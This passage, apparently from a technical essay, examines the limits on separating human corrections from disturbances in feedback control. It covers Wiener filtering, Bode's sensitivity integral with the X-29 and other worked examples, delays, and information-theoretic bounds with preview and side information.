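| *A Data-Driven Approach* | Intentional and accidental contact | 81.6% of samples from new people | Accidental, if recognised |
| Salt Ducaju and colleagues | Human help and fixed obstacles | 93.3% of collisions, 88.9% of human help | Either, depending on its direction |
| Hehli and colleagues | A dummy arm, plastic and aluminium | 91.11% | Human |
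| Song and colleagues | Five instructions | 0.904 macro-F1 | One of the five instructions |
| Li, Shao and Hsu | A firm grip and a passing touch | 97.5% of handovers | A touch, so the robot keeps hold |

The handover robot does well partly because the cases it has to tell apart differ physically, whereas a deliberate push and an accidental one can produce the same force.

### The Wiener filter

In the 1940s, Norbert Wiener worked out how well any filter could do if it relied on frequency alone, for signals whose average power at each frequency stays the same over time. Let the residual be z = h + d, where the correction h and the disturbance d are independent and have mean zero. Their power spectra, P_h and P_d, give the power of each at every frequency.

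A linear filter multiplies z by some number W at each frequency to estimate h. Its error is

h − W(h + d) = (1 − W)h − W d

Since h and d are independent, the power of the error is the sum of two parts:

|1 − W|² P_h + |W|² P_d

Passing more of the signal reduces the loss of the correction but admits more of the disturbance. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the best compromise:

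W = P_h/(P_h + P_d)

Putting this back into the error gives the smallest possible error spectrum:

P_h P_d/(P_h + P_d)

This error is zero only where P_h or P_d is zero, so perfect separation requires spectra that do not overlap. Where they do overlap, the error is at least half of the smaller spectrum. If the two are equal, the best filter passes half of everything, and the error is half of the correction's power.

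The formula assumes that the filter can use the whole recording, including readings from after the moment being estimated. A controller working in real time has only past readings, so it can do no better and usually does worse. Nonlinear methods cannot beat the limit when both signals follow bell curves, but they sometimes can otherwise, such as when people correct the heating only in steps of 4 degrees.

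The limit also applies to a loop that receives both signals at its output. The loop multiplies both by S, while an ideal loop would pass all of h and none of d. Its error is therefore (1 − S)h − S d, which is the filter's error with S in place of W. The best S is P_h/(P_h + P_d), but a real loop may not be able to have that shape, because Bode's sensitivity integral implies that lowering |S| at some frequencies raises it at others.

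Suppose a hand guides an arm with a typical force of 3 newtons. Its power is then 9, in newtons squared, and let it spread evenly from 0 to 1 hertz. Three disturbances with the same total power have very different effects:

| Disturbance | Best W where the hand acts | Power of the error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration from 10 to 20 hertz | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift from 0 to 1 hertz | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 newtons |
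| Drift from 0 to 0.1 hertz | 0.09 below 0.1 hertz, 1 above | 0.82 | 0.9 newtons |

In the last row, the filter recovers the faster part of the guidance perfectly. But it passes only 9% of anything slower than one cycle in 10 seconds, so if the person moves the arm and holds it there, most of the hold disappears from the estimate.

A better model of the arm reduces the drift itself. If friction compensation cuts the drift power in the middle row to a quarter, the best filter passes 80% and the error falls from 4.5 to 1.8. Some error remains because the corrections and the drift still overlap in frequency.

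Real drift often wanders, with a spectrum that grows without limit towards zero frequency as c/f². If the guidance has a constant spectrum a over the frequencies that matter, the best filter is

W = f²/(f² + f_c²), where f_c² = c/a

The washout filter passes exactly this fraction of a signal's power when 1/τ equals 2πf_c. Running the filter once forwards and once backwards over a recording therefore gives the best possible linear estimate. With f_c at 0.1 hertz, this estimate still loses about 15% of the guidance's power between 0 and 1 hertz, and all of a constant push.

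## Bode's sensitivity integral and the price of selective rejection

The best S in the Wiener calculation never exceeds 1, but most real loops have to exceed it somewhere. In the 1940s Hendrik Bode, who worked on feedback amplifiers, found that the integral of ln|S| over all frequencies is fixed, whichever controller the designer chooses. If the plant and controller are stable, the integral is zero, so a loop with |S| below 1 at some frequencies must have |S| above 1 at others, which is called the waterbed effect. Stein (2003) compares a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but not get rid of it.

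The logarithm puts rejection and amplification on one scale. Cutting an input to a tenth contributes ln 0.1, or −2.3, and making it ten times larger contributes +2.3. An input whose size doesn't change contributes ln 1, which is zero.

Bode's integral also applies when a person pushes on a robot arm, because the sensitivity function S gives the fraction of a push on the plant's input that remains after feedback.

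### The integral in continuous time

For a loop that runs continuously, the rule is

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles of L)

where the frequency ω runs from zero to infinity, in radians per second. An unstable pole at p means that, without control, a small deviation grows as e^(pt). Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, give the conditions. The plant and controller must be linear and must not change over time, the closed loop must be stable, and L must shrink at least as fast as 1/s² at high frequencies.

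The proof integrates ln S around a closed path in the complex s-plane. The path runs along the imaginary axis, where the frequencies lie, and returns along a semicircle of radius R in the right half-plane. If L has no unstable poles, ln S has no singularities inside the path, so by Cauchy's theorem the integral is zero. On the semicircle L is small, so ln S is close to −L. L shrinks at least as fast as 1/R² while the semicircle's length grows only as R, so the semicircle's contribution goes to zero as R grows. The integral along the imaginary axis must then be zero too. If L has an unstable pole, S is zero and ln S is infinite there, and the detour around that point adds π times the real part of the pole.

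If L shrinks only as K/s, the semicircle lowers the total by πK/2. With L = K/(s + 1), for example, |S| is below 1 at every frequency. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example L = (s + 1)/s², for which the total is −π/2, but |S| still exceeds 1 at frequencies over 1 radian per second and peaks at about 1.15.

This exception disappears when the loop contains a delay. *A sensitivity tradeoff for plants with time delay* (Freudenberg and Looze, 1987) shows that the total then returns to Bode's value, even when L shrinks only as K/s. Real sensors, computers and motors all add some delay.

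### The rule for a loop that works in steps

A loop that works in steps has a fastest frequency, at which a signal reverses at every step. The band of frequencies is therefore finite, and the rule fixes an average over it:

average of ln|S| = sum of ln|p| over the unstable poles p of L

In discrete time, a pole p is unstable if |p| > 1, and a deviation then grows by a factor of |p| at each step. The loop must be linear, be stable when closed, and wait at least one step before responding to a measurement.

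Emami-Naeini and de Roover prove this without contour integrals. Write L as N/D, a ratio of two polynomials in z, the variable that stands for one step forward in time. Then S = D/(D + N). The roots of D are the poles p of the open loop, and the roots of D + N are the poles q of the closed loop. The one-step wait gives D and D + N the same leading coefficient, so

ln|S| = Σ ln|z − p| − Σ ln|z − q|

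The frequencies lie on the circle |z| = 1. The average of ln|z − a| around this circle is zero if a is on or inside it, and ln|a| if a is outside. For a point inside, |z − a| equals |1 − w| with w = a/z, and ln|1 − w| is the real part of −(w + w²/2 + w³/3 + …). Each power of w makes a whole number of turns as z goes round once, so each averages to zero. For a point outside, |z − a| equals |a||1 − z/a|, and the logarithm of the second factor averages to zero in the same way, which leaves ln|a|. Since the closed loop is stable, every q is inside the circle, so only the unstable poles of L contribute to the total.

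In the worked example, the controller adds half of the error at each step, so L = 0.5/(z − 1) and

S = (z − 1)/(z − 0.5)

Neither 1 nor 0.5 lies outside the circle, so the average of ln|S| is zero.

| Period of the push, in steps | Fraction that survives |
|---|---|
| Constant push | 0 |
| 60 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.57 |
| 8.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.26 |
| 2 (the fastest) | 1.33 |

The loop rejects the slowest 23% of the band and amplifies the rest. The geometric mean of |S| is 0.46 in the lower part and 1.26 in the upper part, so 0.23 × ln 0.46 and 0.77 × ln 1.26 sum to about zero. If someone alternately warmed and cooled the room by 4 degrees at every step, the temperature would swing 5.3 degrees in each direction. A controller that added the whole error instead of half would reject a third of the band but double the fastest pushes.

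A one-step push shows why some amplification is unavoidable. The loop responds only after the push has gone, so in the worked example a one-step push of 4 moves the output by 4, then −2, −1, −0.5 and so on. The squares of these add up to 21.3, compared with 16 for the push alone. A one-step push contains every frequency equally, so a loop that reduced every frequency would bring the total below 16. No loop can do this, because the first step alone contributes 16.

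### What a pass band costs

Suppose corrections and disturbances enter at the same point but occupy different frequencies. Bode's integral permits a pass band for the corrections, because frequencies where |S| = 1 contribute nothing to it. The amplification that balances the rejection must then fit into the remaining frequencies.

Seron and colleagues derive a lower limit on the peak of |S| for a loop that works in steps. If the plant and controller are stable and the loop cuts a fraction a of the band by a factor R, the peak M is at least R^(a/(1 − a)). Their limit makes no allowance for a pass band, but a little arithmetic adds one. Let the pass band take up a fraction b. The total is then

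−a ln R + b × 0 + (rest of the band) = 0

and the rest of the band, a fraction 1 − a − b, can contribute at most (1 − a − b) ln M. So

M ≥ R^(a/(1 − a − b))

The table applies this to a loop that rejects disturbances over 30% of the band.

| Pass band | Lowest possible peak with tenfold rejection | Strongest rejection if the peak may not exceed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 5.0 times |
| 20% of the band | 4.0 | 3.2 times |
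| 40% of the band | 10 | 2.0 times |

The peak is lowest when the loop spreads the amplification evenly over all the frequencies it does not reject. If the pass band leaves corrections unchanged, the remaining frequencies must take more of the amplification. Letting corrections grow a little therefore lowers the peak. If the loop amplifies everything in the 40% pass band by a fifth, the lowest possible peak falls from 10 to 7.8.

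An unstable plant makes all of these numbers worse. Emami-Naeini and de Roover analyze a magnetic levitation system with a pole of size 1.2214, which means that a deviation would grow by 22% at each step without control. The pole adds 0.2 to the average of ln|S|. With the same tenfold rejection over 30% of the band, the lowest possible peaks rise to 3.6, 5.9 and 19.5.

Sampling twice as fast halves the share of the band that the disturbances occupy. Rejecting disturbances tenfold over 15% of the band, with no pass band, forces a sensitivity peak of only 1.5. But this works only if the sensors, motors and plant behave as the model predicts up to the new highest frequency.

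Bode's integral depends only on the magnitude of S, and a correction can keep its size but still be shifted in time. In the worked example, |S| is exactly 1 for a push with a period of 8.7 steps, but the output swings one step ahead of the push. The difference between the two is 71% as large as the push itself. For a correction to pass nearly unchanged, S itself must be close to 1, not only its magnitude. This requires L to be close to zero, so the loop does almost nothing at those frequencies.

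This limit does not apply to a correction that arrives through its own channel and filter, and the theorem does not cover nonlinear controllers. In a linear loop where corrections and disturbances enter only at the same point, the designer can choose which frequencies are amplified but cannot avoid amplifying some.

### Corrections that fall in the peak

Satellite designers call the frequencies just above the rejection band the "penalty region". In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy examined a controller for a reaction wheel, the spinning wheel that turns a satellite. They scaled the controller's bandwidth up and down and recorded the peak of |S|, the gain margin and the phase margin. The gain margin is the factor by which L can grow before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the phase lag that can be added before it does.

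| Bandwidth | Peak | Gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.34 | 5.1 times | 61° |
| 100% | 1.92 | 2.5 times | 44° |
| 150% | 3.29 | 1.6 times | 26° |

The faster designs cancelled slow friction better but amplified disturbances between about 1 and 2 radians per second. Ruth and colleagues conclude that a satellite may point most accurately with a bandwidth well below the maximum the standard margins allow.

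The loop would also amplify a human correction in that range. Someone who tried to rock the output by 1 centimetre at the worst frequency, where the peak is 3.29, would see it move by more than 3 centimetres. They would probably push back, and their reactions, delayed by perhaps a fifth of a second, would become part of the loop. The amplified correction is also shifted in time, so it may be strongest just when the person has started to reverse it.

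The peak, M, also measures how close the loop is to instability. S is 1/(1 + L), so its magnitude is largest where L comes closest to −1, the value at which the loop would sustain an oscillation. The course notes *Limitations for SISO systems* show that this closest distance is 1/M, and derive a gain margin of at least M/(M − 1) and a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin(1/(2M)). A peak of 2 guarantees a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least 29 degrees. For the peak of 10 that came with the 40% pass band, these minimums fall to 1.11 and 5.7 degrees. The actual margins can be larger, but small combined errors in gain and phase could still make that loop unstable. At 10 radians per second, an extra delay of a hundredth of a second adds 5.7 degrees of phase lag.

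### The X-29

In continuous time the band has no upper end, but Stein argues that spreading the amplification thinly over very high frequencies takes a remarkably precise loop. To hold |S| just above 1 over a wide range, L has to follow a near-circle around −1 throughout that range. Real hardware matches its model only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, Ω_a. Beyond it, the designer can count only on L fading quickly.

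Seron and colleagues bound the amplification in that tail. If |L| is at most 0.1 at Ω_a and falls with the square of frequency above it, the tail contributes at most 0.15 Ω_a. Tenfold rejection up to 30% of Ω_a requires 0.69 Ω_a of amplification at other frequencies. Even if the tail contributes its maximum, the lowest possible peak drops only from 2.7 to 2.2. The tail can contribute more if |L| falls more slowly.

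Stein's main example is the X-29, an American research aircraft of the 1980s with forward-swept wings. At some subsonic speeds it had an unstable pole at about 6 radians per second, so a pitch error would double about every 0.12 seconds without control. Stein assumes that |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω_1, stays level at M up to Ω_a, and equals 1 above that. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives

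Ω_1 (ln M − 1) + (Ω_a − Ω_1) ln M = πp

M = exp((πp + Ω_1)/Ω_a)

With p = 6, Ω_1 = 3 and Ω_a = 40 radians per second, M is 1.73. Stein could get a phase margin of at most 35 degrees from a realistic version of this shape, but the military standard required 45. Several design teams had argued for years about why none of them could meet the standard, and the aircraft flew only after the authorities relaxed it. According to Stein, a few lines of arithmetic at the start would have settled the dispute.

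Stein's calculation contains no pass band. Adding one is an extension of his formula, not a result of his. If the designer reserves B radians per second between Ω_1 and Ω_a, where |S| must be 1, the level part of the curve becomes shorter by B, and

M = exp((πp + Ω_1)/(Ω_a − B))

| Pass band, radians per second | Peak for the X-29 | Phase margin that this peak guarantees | Peak for a stable aircraft (p = 0) |
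|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 34° | 1.08 |
| 10 | 2.07 | 28° | 1.11 |
| 20 | 2.98 | 19° | 1.16 |

On a stable aircraft with the same modest rejection, half of the available bandwidth could go to corrections with little increase in peak sensitivity. On the X-29, the instability accounts for 18.8 of the 21.8 in the numerator, and the loop has to balance that amount even if it rejects no gusts. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. For the X-29 that would be 60 radians per second, and by the same reasoning a pass band of 20 for corrections would raise the requirement to 80.

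These numbers depend heavily on Ω_a, and what limits it is in dispute. Stein attributed the 40 radians per second to bending of the fuselage and to the sampling rate of the flight computer. In 2025 Grauer checked this against NASA's records and detailed models of the aircraft, and found that the first bending motion to affect control started at about 70 radians per second and that the computer was fast enough. Grauer traces the limit to the actuators, which began to lag at about 20 radians per second, and to a part of the controller that compensated for the lag by responding to the rate of change. In one model the effective bandwidth was about 25 radians per second with the basic controller. It fell to 16 when Grauer added the sensor and notch filters, and rose to 40 with the compensation. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller's design, whereas Stein had treated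 it as a property of the hardware.

Bode's rule also holds for the same three versions of the loop. Their |S| curves look quite different, but the integral of ln|S| over frequency is 9.587 in each, which is π times that model's unstable pole of 3.05.

Grauer then fitted Stein's formula to the peaks of six X-29 models and got an average Ω_a of 21.4 and Ω_1 of 1.9. With those values and a pole of 6, the predicted peak is 2.6 without a pass band and 6.2 with a pass band of 10 radians per second. A pass band of 20 would use almost all of the available bandwidth. Grauer also tried the method on a newer supersonic aircraft, the X-59, and concluded that it gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design. The pass-band figures are even less certain, because any error in Ω_a matters more after subtracting B. They are good evidence that a pass band raises the peak considerably on a very unstable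 aircraft, but not a reliable estimate of how much.

### Band edges

The calculations so far let |S| jump from one level to another. Seron and colleagues point out that a real controller can only approximate this shape, so the true peak is higher than the calculated limit.

Between a rejection band and a pass band, |L| has to change by a factor of about 100, because tenfold rejection requires |L| to be about 10 and passing a correction to within 10% requires it to be about 0.1. Another of Bode's results links the slope of |L| to the phase of L, provided that the loop has no delay, no unstable poles and no tendency to start in the wrong direction. If |L| falls in inverse proportion to frequency, L lags by about 90 degrees. If |L| falls in inverse proportion to the square of frequency, L lags by about 180 degrees, so L is close to −1, the point of instability, when |L| passes through 1.

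Grauer's guideline for a robust loop is that |L| should fall in inverse proportion to frequency. At that slope, the edge covers a factor of 100 in frequency, so a loop that rejects drift below 0.1 hertz passes corrections faithfully only above 10 hertz. If |L| falls as frequency to the power −1.5, the edge still covers a factor of about 22, and the phase lag of about 135 degrees leaves a phase margin of 45 degrees.

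The Wiener filter perfectly separated vibration between 10 and 20 hertz from the motion of a hand guiding an arm below 1 hertz. A loop that has to cancel the vibration at the output and let the hand's correction through has a much harder job. Its gain must climb from 0.1 at 1 hertz to 10 at 10 hertz, and this rise with the square of frequency advances the phase by about 180 degrees, which brings L close to −1. Above 20 hertz the gain has to come down again. If it falls gently, in inverse proportion to frequency, it does not reach 1 until 200 hertz, so the motors and sensors would have to behave predictably well beyond that.

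### Delays and plants that start the wrong way

At best, a loop with a delay of θ seconds follows its reference exactly but θ seconds late, which gives |S| = 2|sin(ωθ/2)|. This reaches 1 at about 1/θ radians per second and then rises to 2, so *Limitations for SISO systems* gives 1/θ as the limit on the rejection band. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit is 5 radians per second, or 0.8 hertz, so the loop would amplify disturbances at some of the frequencies at which people guide an arm by hand. Giving commands their own filter does not remove the problem. *Performance Limitations in Control Systems with Sensor Time Delays* shows that a sensor delay makes the loop more sensitive to errors in the plant model with or without such a filter.

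A plant that starts the wrong way has a zero at a positive number z, as in the F-16 model whose roll response to the rudder has a zero at 2.177. Seron and colleagues derive a second integral for such plants. It fixes a weighted average of ln|S|, in which each frequency has a weight proportional to

z/(z² + ω²)

For a stable plant and controller, this average is also zero. The weight fades at high frequencies, and the frequencies above z together carry only half of it, so spreading the amplification over higher frequencies no longer works, even with perfect hardware.

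Tenfold rejection at frequencies up to half of z uses 30% of the weight and forces a sensitivity peak of at least 2.6. Extending that rejection to z uses 50% of the weight and raises the minimum peak to 10. In the F-16 model, half of z is 1.09 radians per second and z is 2.18. The same pass-band calculation applies, with weights in place of widths. If tenfold rejection extends to half of z, adding a pass band between z and 2z takes up another 20% of the weight and raises the minimum peak from 2.6 to 3.9.

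If the plant also has an unstable pole at p, the peak is at least |z + p|/|z − p|, even if the designer requires no disturbance rejection and no pass band. Seron and colleagues calculate this bound for a pendulum balanced on a cart, where the controller measures only the cart's position. When the pendulum is as heavy as the cart, their model has z = 1 and p = 1.41, so the peak is at least 5.8. The controller they designed for it had a much higher peak. In such cases, they advise measuring the pendulum's angle directly instead of continuing to tune the controller.

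### An observer with a negative total

Delays usually make the limit tighter, but Muramatsu (2026), in *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer*, analyses a controller that uses delays and avoids the trade-off. It targets disturbances that nearly repeat, such as the ripple in a motor's torque on every turn. A disturbance observer works out what input would explain the measured motion, compares this with the command that the controller sent, and subtracts the difference from the next command. The quasiperiodic version also uses readings from earlier cycles. This gives it a very large loop gain at the frequency of the repetition and at multiples of it:

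L = g × (1 + Φ)/(1 − Φ) × ω_b/(s + ω_b)

Φ delays a signal by about one cycle and smooths it, g sets the width of the rejected bands, and ω_b sets the frequency at which the magnitude of L starts to fall. Muramatsu proves that the integral of ln|S| over frequency is −πgω_b/2. With g = 1 and ω_b = 100 radians per second, the integral is −157, compared with zero for an ordinary stable loop.

The result agrees with Bode's rule, because this loop belongs to the exception for an L that shrinks only as K/s. Expanding the fraction gives

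(1 + Φ)/(1 − Φ) = 1 + 2Φ + 2Φ² + …

The 1 at the start represents a path with no delay. Along this path, L shrinks as gω_b/s, so K = gω_b. The exception then gives a total of −πK/2, which matches Muramatsu's result. This path makes the total negative, and the delays create the high gain at the repeating frequencies.

A negative total does not prevent amplification at particular frequencies. Muramatsu relies on the phase of L to prevent it. If the phase stays within 90 degrees of zero, the real part of L is never negative, so |1 + L| is at least 1 and |S| is at most 1. The observer meets this condition if ω_b is far above the highest frequency it has to reject. In tests with ω_b below that frequency, |S| repeatedly rose above 1 even though the total stayed negative.

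The digital version must respond to a measurement within the same step, whereas the discrete rule assumes a one-step delay. With the settings above and a step of one millisecond, the average of ln|S| is −0.087. This is small compared with the −0.69 needed for tenfold rejection of 30% of the band, but it is enough for the observer, which rejects repeating disturbances only below 10 radians per second, or 0.3% of the band. Bode's rule barely limits rejection in that range. Under the rule, an ordinary loop with a one-step delay could reject the whole range tenfold with a peak |S| of only 1.007, if the hardware were accurate enough.

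On a real machine, the computer and the motor would delay the direct path too. Freudenberg and Looze's result suggests the total would then return to zero, although their theorem covers simpler loops than this one. According to Muramatsu, the effect of different methods of converting the design to digital form is an open problem.

The observer's effect on a person's push against the machine depends on whether the push repeats. With the settings above, the observer weakens signals by about 30% or more at half of the frequencies below 10 radians per second, so an isolated slow nudge loses part of its effect. It cancels a steady push along with the ripple, because a push that is the same in every cycle is a perfectly repeating signal.

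## How side information changes the limit

Bode's rule covers only linear controllers, but information theory gives a limit that also covers adaptive and learned ones. It also quantifies the benefit of extra information about a disturbance.

### Entropy rate and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is. For a quantity x with probability density p(x), it is

h(x) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx

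in bits. If x is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width w, the entropy is log₂ w, so halving the range lowers it by one bit. Halving the standard deviation of a bell curve also lowers its entropy by one bit.

The entropy rate of a signal is the entropy of each new value, given all the values before it. A signal can vary widely and still have a low entropy rate if its past nearly determines the next value.

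Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another. Suppose sunshine will add between 0 and 4 degrees to a room, with every value equally likely. A forecast of whether it will add more than 2 degrees halves the range, so it supplies one bit. The information rate is the mutual information per time step.

### What no controller can cancel

A causal controller uses only the present and the past. In *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007) proved that without advance information, a causal controller cannot make the error's entropy rate lower than the disturbance's.

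In the room from the worked example, let d be the outside push at some step and u the controller's change to the heating, so that the room misses its target by e = d + u. The controller chose u before this d arrived, so u can depend only on earlier disturbances, the starting state and perhaps some random numbers of the controller's own. Given all of those, u is a fixed number, and adding it to d shifts d's possible values without narrowing their range. Anyone who predicts e from its own earlier values has no more information than that, so the entropy rate of e is at least that of d.

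The loop must wait at least one step before it responds, but neither the plant nor the controller has to be linear.

Feedback can still reduce the error if part of the disturbance is predictable. The table gives the typical size of the room's error for two kinds of disturbance. In the first, the disturbance at each step is an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1 degree. In the second, the disturbance starts from its previous value and changes at each step by a random amount with the same standard deviation.

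| Controller | Fresh push at every step | Wandering push |
|---|---|---|
| Constant heating | 1.00 | Grows without limit |
| Adds half of the error | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Adds the whole error | 1.41 | 1.00 |

No controller can get below 1.00 in either column, because 1 degree of each new push is unpredictable. The best policy against fresh pushes is to do nothing.

For a linear loop with Gaussian disturbances, the change in entropy rate equals the average of log₂|S|, so for a stable plant this result is another form of Bode's rule. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Discrete-Time Control and Filtering Limitations* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2023) credits Zang and Iglesias with first making the connection.

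A nonlinear controller does have one real advantage, which is better prediction. Take a disturbance that starts somewhere between −1 and 1 and then follows the rule

next value = 1 − 2 × (current value)²

A disturbance generated by a deterministic rule can have a flat power spectrum, like that of noise, in which case a linear loop cannot reduce its average power. A controller that had learned the rule could cancel every value after the first. This is consistent with the entropy limit, since the later values add no new information. But a controller that predicts disturbances well may also predict people. If someone nudges a robot arm at the same point in every cycle, a learned controller that treats the nudge as a disturbance could begin to oppose it before the person touches the arm.

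### Limits on learned controllers

Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, turned the entropy argument into limits on the size of the error. Let h be the entropy of the current disturbance given all the earlier ones. For any causal plant and any causal controller,

root-mean-square error ≥ 2^h/√(2π × 2.718)

largest possible error ≥ 2^h/2

If the unpredictable part of the disturbance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then h is about 2.05 bits and the first limit is 1, as in the table. The limits hold for every function a neural network might approximate, which Fang and Zhu point out is a very wide range. Reinforcement learning cannot get below them either, however long it trains.

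A second paper by Fang and Zhu, *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020), covers linear plants that may be unstable. Instability multiplies the limits on the error, measured at the plant's input, by the product of the magnitudes of the unstable poles. For the magnetic levitation system with a pole of 1.2214, every controller leaves an error at least 22% larger than the limit for a stable plant.

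In the simple room, the best rule is to cancel the predicted part of the disturbance and leave the rest. For bell-curve disturbances that rule is linear, and it is best whether the designer averages the size of the error, its square or any higher power. Fang and Zhu also argue that against bell-curve disturbances, the best controller must be nonlinear unless the designer is minimising the mean square. This does not follow, because although a linear controller leaves a bell-curve error, which cannot reach their limit for the other measures, no nonlinear controller can reach it either. No controller can reshape the part of the disturbance it could not predict.

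Other papers extend the theory to more kinds of system. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) generalises Bode's formula to nonlinear systems. *Sensitivity Analysis of Continuous-Time Linear Control Systems* (2018) derives a continuous-time version from the difference between two information rates. Wan and colleagues relate the information rate to the time-averaged control cost for nonlinear or time-varying plants.

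These results all concern the average size or unpredictability of a signal, not success at a task. An average error of 1 degree may be harmless in a living room but ruinous in an incubator. The entropy limit also does not protect a person's steady push, because the push is perfectly predictable after its first step. The limits do not rule out a nonlinear controller that recognises corrections by their size, though it still could not remove the unpredictable part of the disturbance.

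### A preview of the disturbance

The limit changes when the controller learns of a disturbance before it arrives. Martins and colleagues study a setup where a disturbance takes some number of steps to reach the plant. Meanwhile, an encoder observes the disturbance and sends a description to the controller over a separate channel with capacity C, the most bits it can carry reliably per step. They compare this to an animal that sees or hears a physical contact coming, limited by its eyesight, hearing and brain.

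Their main result, as Martins and colleagues write it, is

(entropy rate of e) − (entropy rate of d) ≥ sum of log₂|p| over the unstable poles p − C

The C appears because u can now depend on the upcoming push. The message reduces uncertainty about that push by at most C bits per step, so the error's entropy rate can fall by at most the same amount. The poles appear because an unstable plant magnifies any uncertainty about its starting state. A pole of 2 doubles that uncertainty at every step, so the signal that keeps the plant under control must carry at least one bit per step about that state.

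The controller can be nonlinear, vary over time or work with discrete symbols. The other assumptions are stricter:

- The plant is linear, and its state stays bounded in mean square.
- The disturbance consists of independent random numbers passed through a stable linear filter.
- The random numbers, the starting state, the measurement noise and the noise in the channel are independent of each other.

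If the random numbers also follow a bell curve and the error settles into a steady statistical pattern, the result has a frequency form:

average of log₂ S ≥ sum of log₂|p| − C

S is now the square root of the ratio of the error's power to the disturbance's power at each frequency, in the limit of no measurement noise. For a linear loop without a preview, this equals the magnitude of the usual sensitivity function. For a nonlinear loop, S can change with the disturbance, so a measurement made with one kind of disturbance may not apply to another. When C = 0, the right-hand side is Bode's total, and a preview lowers it by at most C.

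Martins and colleagues also show that a controller can reach this bound. Their example uses a channel with Gaussian noise and a plant that a stable linear controller can stabilise. The encoder sends the newest part of the disturbance, which cannot be predicted from its past, and the controller subtracts its best estimate of that part. The remainder is 2^(−C) times as large, and ordinary feedback then acts on it. A preview of 1 bit halves the disturbance at every frequency, but it requires a forecast that explains 75% of the variance in each new part. A preview of 0.2 bits requires a forecast that explains only 24%.

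The bound does not depend on how early the warning arrives. The same bound applies to a camera that detects a bump half a second ahead and one that detects it a tenth of a second ahead, if both send the same number of bits. With other kinds of channel, a shorter warning may make the bound impossible to reach. Martins and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a limit that accounts for warning time.

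### What a preview buys

Return to the loop that rejects 30% of its band tenfold and passes 20% unchanged, and so has to amplify the other half about 4.0 times. Tenfold rejection is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and 30% of that is 1.00. If M is the amplification in the remaining half of the band, the frequency form gives

0.5 × log₂ M ≥ 1.00 − C

A preview that provides 0.2 bits per sample lowers the smallest possible M to about 3.0, and one that provides about 1 bit per sample removes the need for amplification. If the plant were the magnetic levitation system, the first 0.29 bits would only offset its instability.

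These figures apply only to the disturbance in the preview. The preview usually doesn't include a person's push at the same point, so only the feedback part of the controller acts on that push, and Bode's original rule still governs the feedback. The table shows this for the scheme in which the preview shrinks the disturbance equally at all frequencies. The last two columns extend the theorem by arithmetic.

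| Preview, bits per sample | Disturbance outside the rejection and pass bands | Unannounced push in the pass band | Unannounced push outside both bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 times | 1.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.2 | 3.0 times | 1.15 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.0 | 1.0 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |

In the last row, the loop no longer amplifies the disturbance anywhere, but it doubles a person's push over 70% of the band.

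It would be better to use the same bit entirely on the 30% of the band that needs rejection. The controller could then cancel the disturbance there from the preview alone and turn its feedback off, which would leave the person's push unchanged at every frequency. One bit is enough for this in theory if the disturbance is Gaussian, but the encoder would have to compress long stretches of the disturbance at a time, so it would need to see the disturbance far in advance. The plant would also have to be stable, and without feedback the controller could not correct for errors in the model.

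### News that arrives late

Often the controller learns about a disturbance only after it has struck. Zhao, Gupta and Cortes (2015) study this case in *The effect of delayed side information on fundamental limitations of disturbance attenuation*, again with a channel of limited capacity. They show that if the plant is stable without control, delayed information cannot lower the average of log S. The likely reason is that the entropy argument already covers controllers that use every earlier disturbance, so a message repeating those disturbances adds nothing.

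If the plant is unstable, Zhao and colleagues find that delayed side information about the disturbance can help, even when the disturbance is pure noise. Consider a plant whose deviation doubles at every step, with a disturbance that shifts only the output. The controller measures the sum of the two, so it cannot determine the deviation exactly, and its error doubles at every step too. If it receives the exact value of each disturbance one step late, it can subtract that value from the previous measurement to recover the previous deviation, then use its record of its own actions to calculate the current one. The loop can then hold the plant still without amplifying the disturbance. Without the side information, the average of log₂|S| for a linear loop would be 1 bit.

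### A label on the correction

None of these theorems distinguishes a correction from a disturbance. They measure how much better a loop can cancel an incoming signal when it has information about that signal, but a person making a correction does not want the loop to cancel it. A label that identifies an input as a correction helps in a different way, because the loop can then avoid cancelling that input.

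Suppose that a meter measures a correction h that shifts the output directly, and that the loop's own actions do not affect the reading. The controller can add h to its reference. Since S + T = 1, the output becomes

y = T(r + h) + S(h + d) = T r + h + S d

The whole correction passes at every frequency, whatever S is. Subtracting h from the measured output has the same effect. The disturbance still passes through S, so the label doesn't change Bode's total, but the loop no longer needs the pass band. Removing it reduces the lowest possible peak in the example from 4.0 to 2.7. If the pass band stayed in place, a preview of the disturbance would have to supply about 0.28 bits per sample to lower the peak that far.

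This depends on knowing the size of the correction as well as its source. If a person only presses a button to signal that they are making a correction, the controller still has to estimate the correction h from the residual h + d, where d is the disturbance. Adding the whole residual to the reference adds the disturbance too, as with the windows described earlier.

A late label can also help a lot on a stable plant, where late information about a disturbance does not improve the bound. Suppose the fan heater has been adding 4 degrees for three steps, and the room has cooled from 24 to 20.5, when someone explains that the heater is deliberate. Once the reference moves to 24, the room warms back up, passing through 22.3 and 23.1. The label helps because it changes the target, which still matters after the push has begun.

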